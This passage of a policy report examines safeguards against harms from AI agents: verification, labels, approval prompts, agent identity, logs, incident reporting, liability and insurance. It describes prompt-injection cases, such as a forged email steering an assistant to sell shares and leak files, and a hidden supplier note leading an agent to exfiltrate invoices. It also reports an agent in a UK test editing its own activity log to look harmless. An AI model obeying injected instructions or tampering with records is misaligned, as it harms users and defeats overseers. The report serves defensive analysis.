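Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real, unique human. An organisation checks each person once, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan, and issues a cryptographic credential. In a well-designed system, the person can use the credential to open one account on a website without revealing their name, and the issuer cannot tell which account is theirs.

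Such a system would limit the number of accounts more than it would limit automation. Each member of the Zurich team could have opened one account and let AI write for it, but the team would have struggled to open 34. A larger operator could rent other people's credentials. At $20 each, a thousand would cost $20,000, which is expensive for a prankster but not for a state. Schroeder and colleagues add that attackers can hijack verified accounts, and suggest repeating the checks periodically.

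Many people have no identity documents, and others have good reason not to trust whoever checks them. A dissident could face arrest if a government obtained the issuer's records. The people whom the Zurich accounts imitated, such as survivors of sexual abuse, include some of those most likely to leave a forum that demanded a face scan. After the experiment, Reddit said it would do more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 news report that the site might soon ask to see users' faces.

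A site could reduce the harm by making verification optional and showing readers which accounts have passed. Anonymous users could then keep posting, although readers might take them less seriously.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that shows where it came from, such as which camera took a photograph and which program edited it. It can help a reader check an image from a news agency. It would have done little about the Zurich comments, because anyone can retype or copy text without its record. A screenshot of an image also lacks the record, so a missing record does not prove that an image is fake.

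Records that include a name, a location or a device's serial number can expose anonymous speakers. Someone who films police violence may need to remove that information before publishing, and viewers could then trust the video less. Signing systems should therefore let people prove that a camera made a recording without identifying the camera's owner.

### Labels and Article 50

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must disclose this.

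Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems on the market before that date until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The proposal did not delay the other duties.

The rule on public-interest text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator who checked every comment, as the Zurich team did, might try to use this exception, though an anonymous operator could hardly claim to have accepted responsibility. The duty to reveal that an account is AI would fit such cases better.

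Labels mainly affect people who obey the law. A malicious operator can run a private model that adds no marks, or reword marked text to remove the mark. Labels could also make unlabelled accounts seem more trustworthy than they are. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, and that independent auditors should also examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

Labelling AI-written posts harms anonymous speakers less than requiring proof of personhood, because a label can reveal that AI wrote something without revealing who posted it. But readers may dismiss a labelled post whose author used AI to translate it or to disguise a recognisable writing style. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing from the marking rule, which should protect some of these users.

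Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI. A forum that wanted such help could therefore use a labelled bot, without accounts that pose as survivors or simulate a crowd.

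## Which safeguards fit which harm

The three harms differ in how fast they happen, whether anyone can undo them, how soon somebody notices, and who can step in, so a safeguard against one may not work against another. For example, a label telling forum readers that they were talking to an AI would not have helped Knight Capital, and a limit on order size would not have protected Scott Shambaugh.

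| | Market losses | Leaked data | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often seconds | One message is enough | Minutes in a market, months for a reputation |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel some trades; cryptocurrency transfers are usually final | Nobody can recall a copy, though owners can revoke passwords and keys | A correction reaches only some readers |
| Detectability | High for a crash or missing money, low for collusion | Low, since copying a file leaves the original in place | High in public, low in a private report |
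| Who can stop it | Owner, broker or exchange | Owner or mail system, before the data leaves | Owner or platform; afterwards, anyone who can contradict it |

Prevention matters most for data leaks, because little can be done afterwards. Bad trades can sometimes be reversed, but they can pile up before a person reacts, so trading agents need automatic limits. Whether a false statement gets corrected depends largely on whether someone who knows better sees it.

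### Four points at which a safeguard can act

The first safeguards apply before an agent starts work and limit what it may do, for example by giving it a small budget or access to only one folder. Others check an action just before it happens. The exchange, mail system or platform that receives the action can also apply its own controls, such as a circuit breaker. After that, the only option is to repair the harm by cancelling a trade, revoking a key, publishing a correction or paying compensation.

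Controls at the receiving end also work on agents whose owners took no care, but they can miss patterns that spread across several firms. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that financial regulators run their own monitoring programs on anonymised data from many firms, in addition to controls beside each model, controls at each firm and independent audits. This might catch collusion that looks innocent in any one firm's records, but it is a proposal, and firms would have to share the data.

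### One assistant with three powers

Suppose Maria has an assistant that can read and send email, trade shares through her brokerage account and post on her public social media page. Someone posing as her accountant sends an email that falsely says Northfield, a listed company, is insolvent and asks for her files on it. The assistant reads the email, sells her $60,000 of Northfield shares, sends the files to the forger and posts the false claim to her followers. The table shows how one safeguard of each kind would apply to all three actions.

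| Safeguard | The sale | The files | The post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: trades of at most $2,000 a day | Cuts the sale from $60,000 to $2,000 | No effect | No effect |
| Check: recipient must be in Maria's contacts | No effect | Blocks the email | No effect, since a public post has no set recipient |
| Receiving end: broker, mail system and platform each wait ten minutes | Time to cancel, but the price may move | Time to cancel | Time to cancel |
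| Repair: reverse the action | Maria buys the shares back | The forger keeps a copy | Some readers miss the correction |

If Northfield's price rises by 5% before Maria buys the shares back, she loses $3,000 without the trading limit and $100 with it. The limit doesn't protect the clients named in her files. The ten-minute wait helps only if she looks at her phone during it. Delaying a post or an email does almost no harm, but if the bad news is real, delaying a trade could cost her more than the mistake the wait was meant to prevent.

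Some safeguards work against all three harms because they address the cause instead of the harm. An information-flow rule could stop the assistant from trading, sending or posting because of an outside email unless Maria agreed. It would not catch an error in carrying out Maria's own request, such as selling 1,000 shares when she asked for 100. She could also use three assistants, each with one of the powers. The one that reads email could do little harm by itself, although Maria would have to pass instructions between them.

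A kill switch would stop the assistant's later actions, but these three would already be complete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop control.

### Asking a person first

Human approval could apply to every harm, since a person can judge a trade, a file or a post, but reviewers' time limits how many actions they can check. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes about 8.3 hours. Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic".

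Human reviewers also miss many dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with its own automated check.

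In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked roughly 60% of those seven. They let the assistant buy an unrequested $25 lounge pass in 32% of cases, read private messages in 35%, and announce publicly that the user was travelling in 21%. The 60% figure slightly understates how well they did, because 88% of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Without that action, they blocked 68%.

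Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

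In a test of different approval prompts, 80 volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With a screen that repeated the user's original instruction and described the combined effect of the earlier steps, they approved 24% and took 33 seconds. They also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 86% instead of 92%. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain list of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between 32.5% and 24% could be chance.

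These results differ partly because half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' test were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Ordinary work is more like Anthropic's test, so 13.6% may be the better guide to what happens in practice.

Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

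### Reserving approval for large or irreversible actions

Microsoft argued in a response to NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This could save a lot of time. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 actions would include eight irreversible ones. If the software also referred a dozen large or unusual actions, a person spending two minutes on each of the 20 would finish in 40 minutes.

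But fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful review. Yan also tested a design in which people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the people who had to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan added some later recruits to this group alone, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to leave every hard decision until a prompt appears.

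People seem to engage more with whole plans than with individual permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections probably concern the plans' quality rather than their safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

For Maria's assistant, a sensible arrangement might be:

- Let it search, read and write drafts without asking.
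- Block what it never needs to do, such as sending out her whole mailbox.
- Ask her before a trade that takes the day's total above $2,000, a file sent to a new address, or a public post that names a person or company.
- Show her the effect and the reason, for example that it wants to sell all her Northfield shares because of one email.
- Do nothing if she does not answer, and ask again if the price or the text has changed.

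Software outside the assistant has to apply these rules and sort actions correctly. When Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Fixed rules for the few tools that can pay, send or publish would be more dependable, though a general-purpose web browser can do all three.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found four browser agents that asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments and log-ins. This protects money but does little against a leak or a false accusation, because an agent that is already logged in can send a file or publish a post without making a payment or logging in again.

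*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible. It also advises against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

### Identifying agents

An agent can give its name when it visits a website, but any other program can give the same name. A digital signature is harder to fake. The company that runs the agent signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that the website can use to check the signature. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses, while six made their traffic look like that of an ordinary browser.

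AI agents have a reason to pose as ordinary browsers, because websites refuse them more often when they identify themselves. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited popular websites with two programs that were identical except that one called itself ChatGPT's agent and the other an ordinary browser. The sites refused the declared agent 21% of the time and showed it a different page another 5% of the time. When the program claimed to be Firefox, 0.5% refused it. Verifying an agent's identity helps, since Anthropic's genuine Claude fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an impostor.

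A signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not who instructed it. Linking each action to a named person would help victims, but websites could use it to track what people read, buy and write. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents should prove by default that somebody has authorised them, without naming that person. The agent's provider could keep the name and disclose it under a court order. This would not work for someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who ran the agent on a private machine, unless websites refused unsigned agents. That would also shut out hobbyists and small developers who have no provider to vouch for them.

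Standards are at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper from February. The proposed project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

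### Activity logs

A log records what an agent did, when, with which tool and on whose authority. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) argues that investigators also need to know the agent's configuration and how authority passed from one agent to another. Without that information, they may see that an agent sent a file but not which person or program told it to.

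The agent should not be able to change its own log. One agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A log can also help the agent. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet software had recorded incoming tokens, the restarted session could have read that record.

The main objection is privacy. A full log of Maria's assistant would be a second copy of her mailbox, which a thief or a curious employee could read. The log could instead hold the time, the recipient and a "hash" of each file, a short code computed from its contents. An investigator who found a leaked file could compute its hash and look for a match in the log. But a hash would not help much if the agent had reworded the information, so making the log more private also makes it less useful.

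Logs are easier to store than to review. If a log entry takes up 2 kilobytes, 1,000 actions a day add about 0.7 gigabytes a year. Reviewing 1% of the entries for two minutes each takes 20 minutes a day. If nobody reviews the log, it mainly helps to explain the harm afterwards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 12 of the 30 agents offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a limit.

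### Incident reporting

People affected by an incident can learn what happened from a report, and others can learn that they might have the same problem. Breach notification covers personal data, but there is no similar general duty to report a false tip or a flood of messages on somebody's wiki. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The law mainly addresses catastrophic danger, so a single false tip to the police probably would not qualify.

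Reporting might have helped most in the case of the published screenshots. If the company whose agents adopted the workaround in July had noticed and reported it then, others could have checked their own agents two months before Glow's warnings.

Companies have reasons to stay quiet about incidents, since a report can become evidence in a lawsuit or help attackers if it describes an unrepaired flaw. Aviation regulators in the United States deal with the first problem by offering pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. A similar scheme for AI could require companies to send the victim a short notice within days, then a fuller, confidential report to a central body. It would need a threshold for reporting, or a small firm might spend more time reporting harmless errors than fixing serious ones.

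The effect of all three measures would have varied a good deal between the cases:

| Case | Identification | Activity log | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No change, since exchanges knew who sent the orders | Little change, since staff already had 97 warning emails | Too late for Knight, but useful to other brokers |
| Published screenshots | Could have separated agents' uploads from developers' own | Could have revealed the new public folders | Could have warned other companies in July |
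| Attack on Shambaugh | Could have shortened the search for the operator | Could have shown whether the operator ordered it | Little change, since the attack was public |
| False tip to police | Could have let the police filter or question it | Existed, but nobody found the tip for 72 days | Could have saved up to nine days |

### Who may be liable

Suppose Northfield's shares fall after the assistant's post and a stranger sells at a loss. The stranger cannot sue the assistant itself but could try four kinds of defendant. (The operator runs the agent and sets its permissions, and is sometimes also the user.)

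| Defendant | Argument for liability | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| User (Maria) | She let the assistant post in her name | She may not have foreseen this |
| Operator (the firm that runs the assistant) | It could have required approval for such posts | It may owe the stranger no duty |
| Developer of the AI model | It knew that outside text could mislead the model | It may not have foreseen this use |
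| Platform (the social network) | It could have delayed or removed the post | The law often protects sites that host other people's posts |

Agency law, one of the two bodies of law that matter most here, covers people who act for others. An employer is bound by a contract an employee signs within the authority the employer gave them, or appeared to give them. An AI agent is not a legal person, so agency law does not apply to it directly. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) predicts that US courts will look to the people and companies behind the agent. If Maria had told her assistant to sell 100 shares and it sold 1,000, her broker would probably hold her to the trade, because the order came through her account and the assistant appeared to have her authority.

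Cases are harder when nobody gave the agent the authority it used. Tang and Saadé point out that an employee's job has fairly predictable boundaries, while an agent's behaviour depends on its model, settings, tools and memory. A court can ask whether a delivery driver was still on the job when an accident happened, but it is less clear how to ask this about a coding agent that invented its own way of sharing screenshots.

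To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused a foreseeable loss. Negligence law suits software reasonably well because a court can judge the human decisions around the agent, including what permissions it had and whether anyone tested or monitored it. But courts in England and much of the United States rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses to a stranger. The stranger who sold Northfield shares would probably face this obstacle, unlike someone hurt by a robot arm.

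When the parties have an agreement, the contract usually applies first. The terms for the retail trading agents described earlier already put the risk of bad decisions on the customer.

### What the law leaves unsettled

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not settle how they should share the blame. Texas focuses instead on intentional misconduct, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, so the result may depend on the state. PYMNTS reports that in a discrimination case against the software company Workday, a court accepted at an early stage that Workday's screening tool could count as an agent of the employers who used it. That would let victims sue the vendor as well as the employer.

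Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that these rules assume one agent with one chain of command. If Maria's assistant uses another company's research agent, which relies on a third company's search agent, a false claim could start with any of the three. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that would let a court trace the claim to its source. This seems right, since a victim could hardly prove who was careless without those records.

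The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI liability in July 2026. It concluded that English law can mostly handle AI harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is influential but does not bind the courts. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for unforeseeable uses. This puts much of the risk on the people and firms that deploy agents.

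A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, reports that a court may view a victim's evidence more favourably if the defendant failed to keep records. This gives operators a reason to keep logs even when no rule requires them. The summary also reports the taskforce's view that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent. That is hard to reconcile with Breeden's view if "oversee" means checking every action. A court could reasonably accept that a professional need only approve the important actions and check samples of the rest, but no ruling has established this. The taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further.

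The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own, so it would do little about most of the harms described here. People whose personal data leaks can instead seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation. For most other claims, victims must rely on national law, because the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

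The online guide *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, from Agent Liability EU, states that the business that deployed the agent is liable, not the model's provider. This claim is too strong, since it relies partly on the Air Canada chatbot ruling, which came from a Canadian tribunal.

Banks often refund unauthorised payments, but in all three places it is unclear whether a payment counts as authorised when the customer approved the agent but not the purchase. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability for mistaken payments among the issues regulators still have to resolve, and the UK Treasury plans to consult on payments by AI agents.

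### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims when an operator cannot, and insurers could charge less to firms that limit permissions and keep good logs. There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Tang and Saadé report that insurers are struggling to classify and price losses for which no human is clearly to blame. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, which is much harder to insure than thousands of unrelated accidents. Cover also tends to depend on whether someone acted maliciously. A cyber-attack policy might pay for data stolen through a flaw like EchoLeak, but not for screenshots that a company's own agent published or for tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away.
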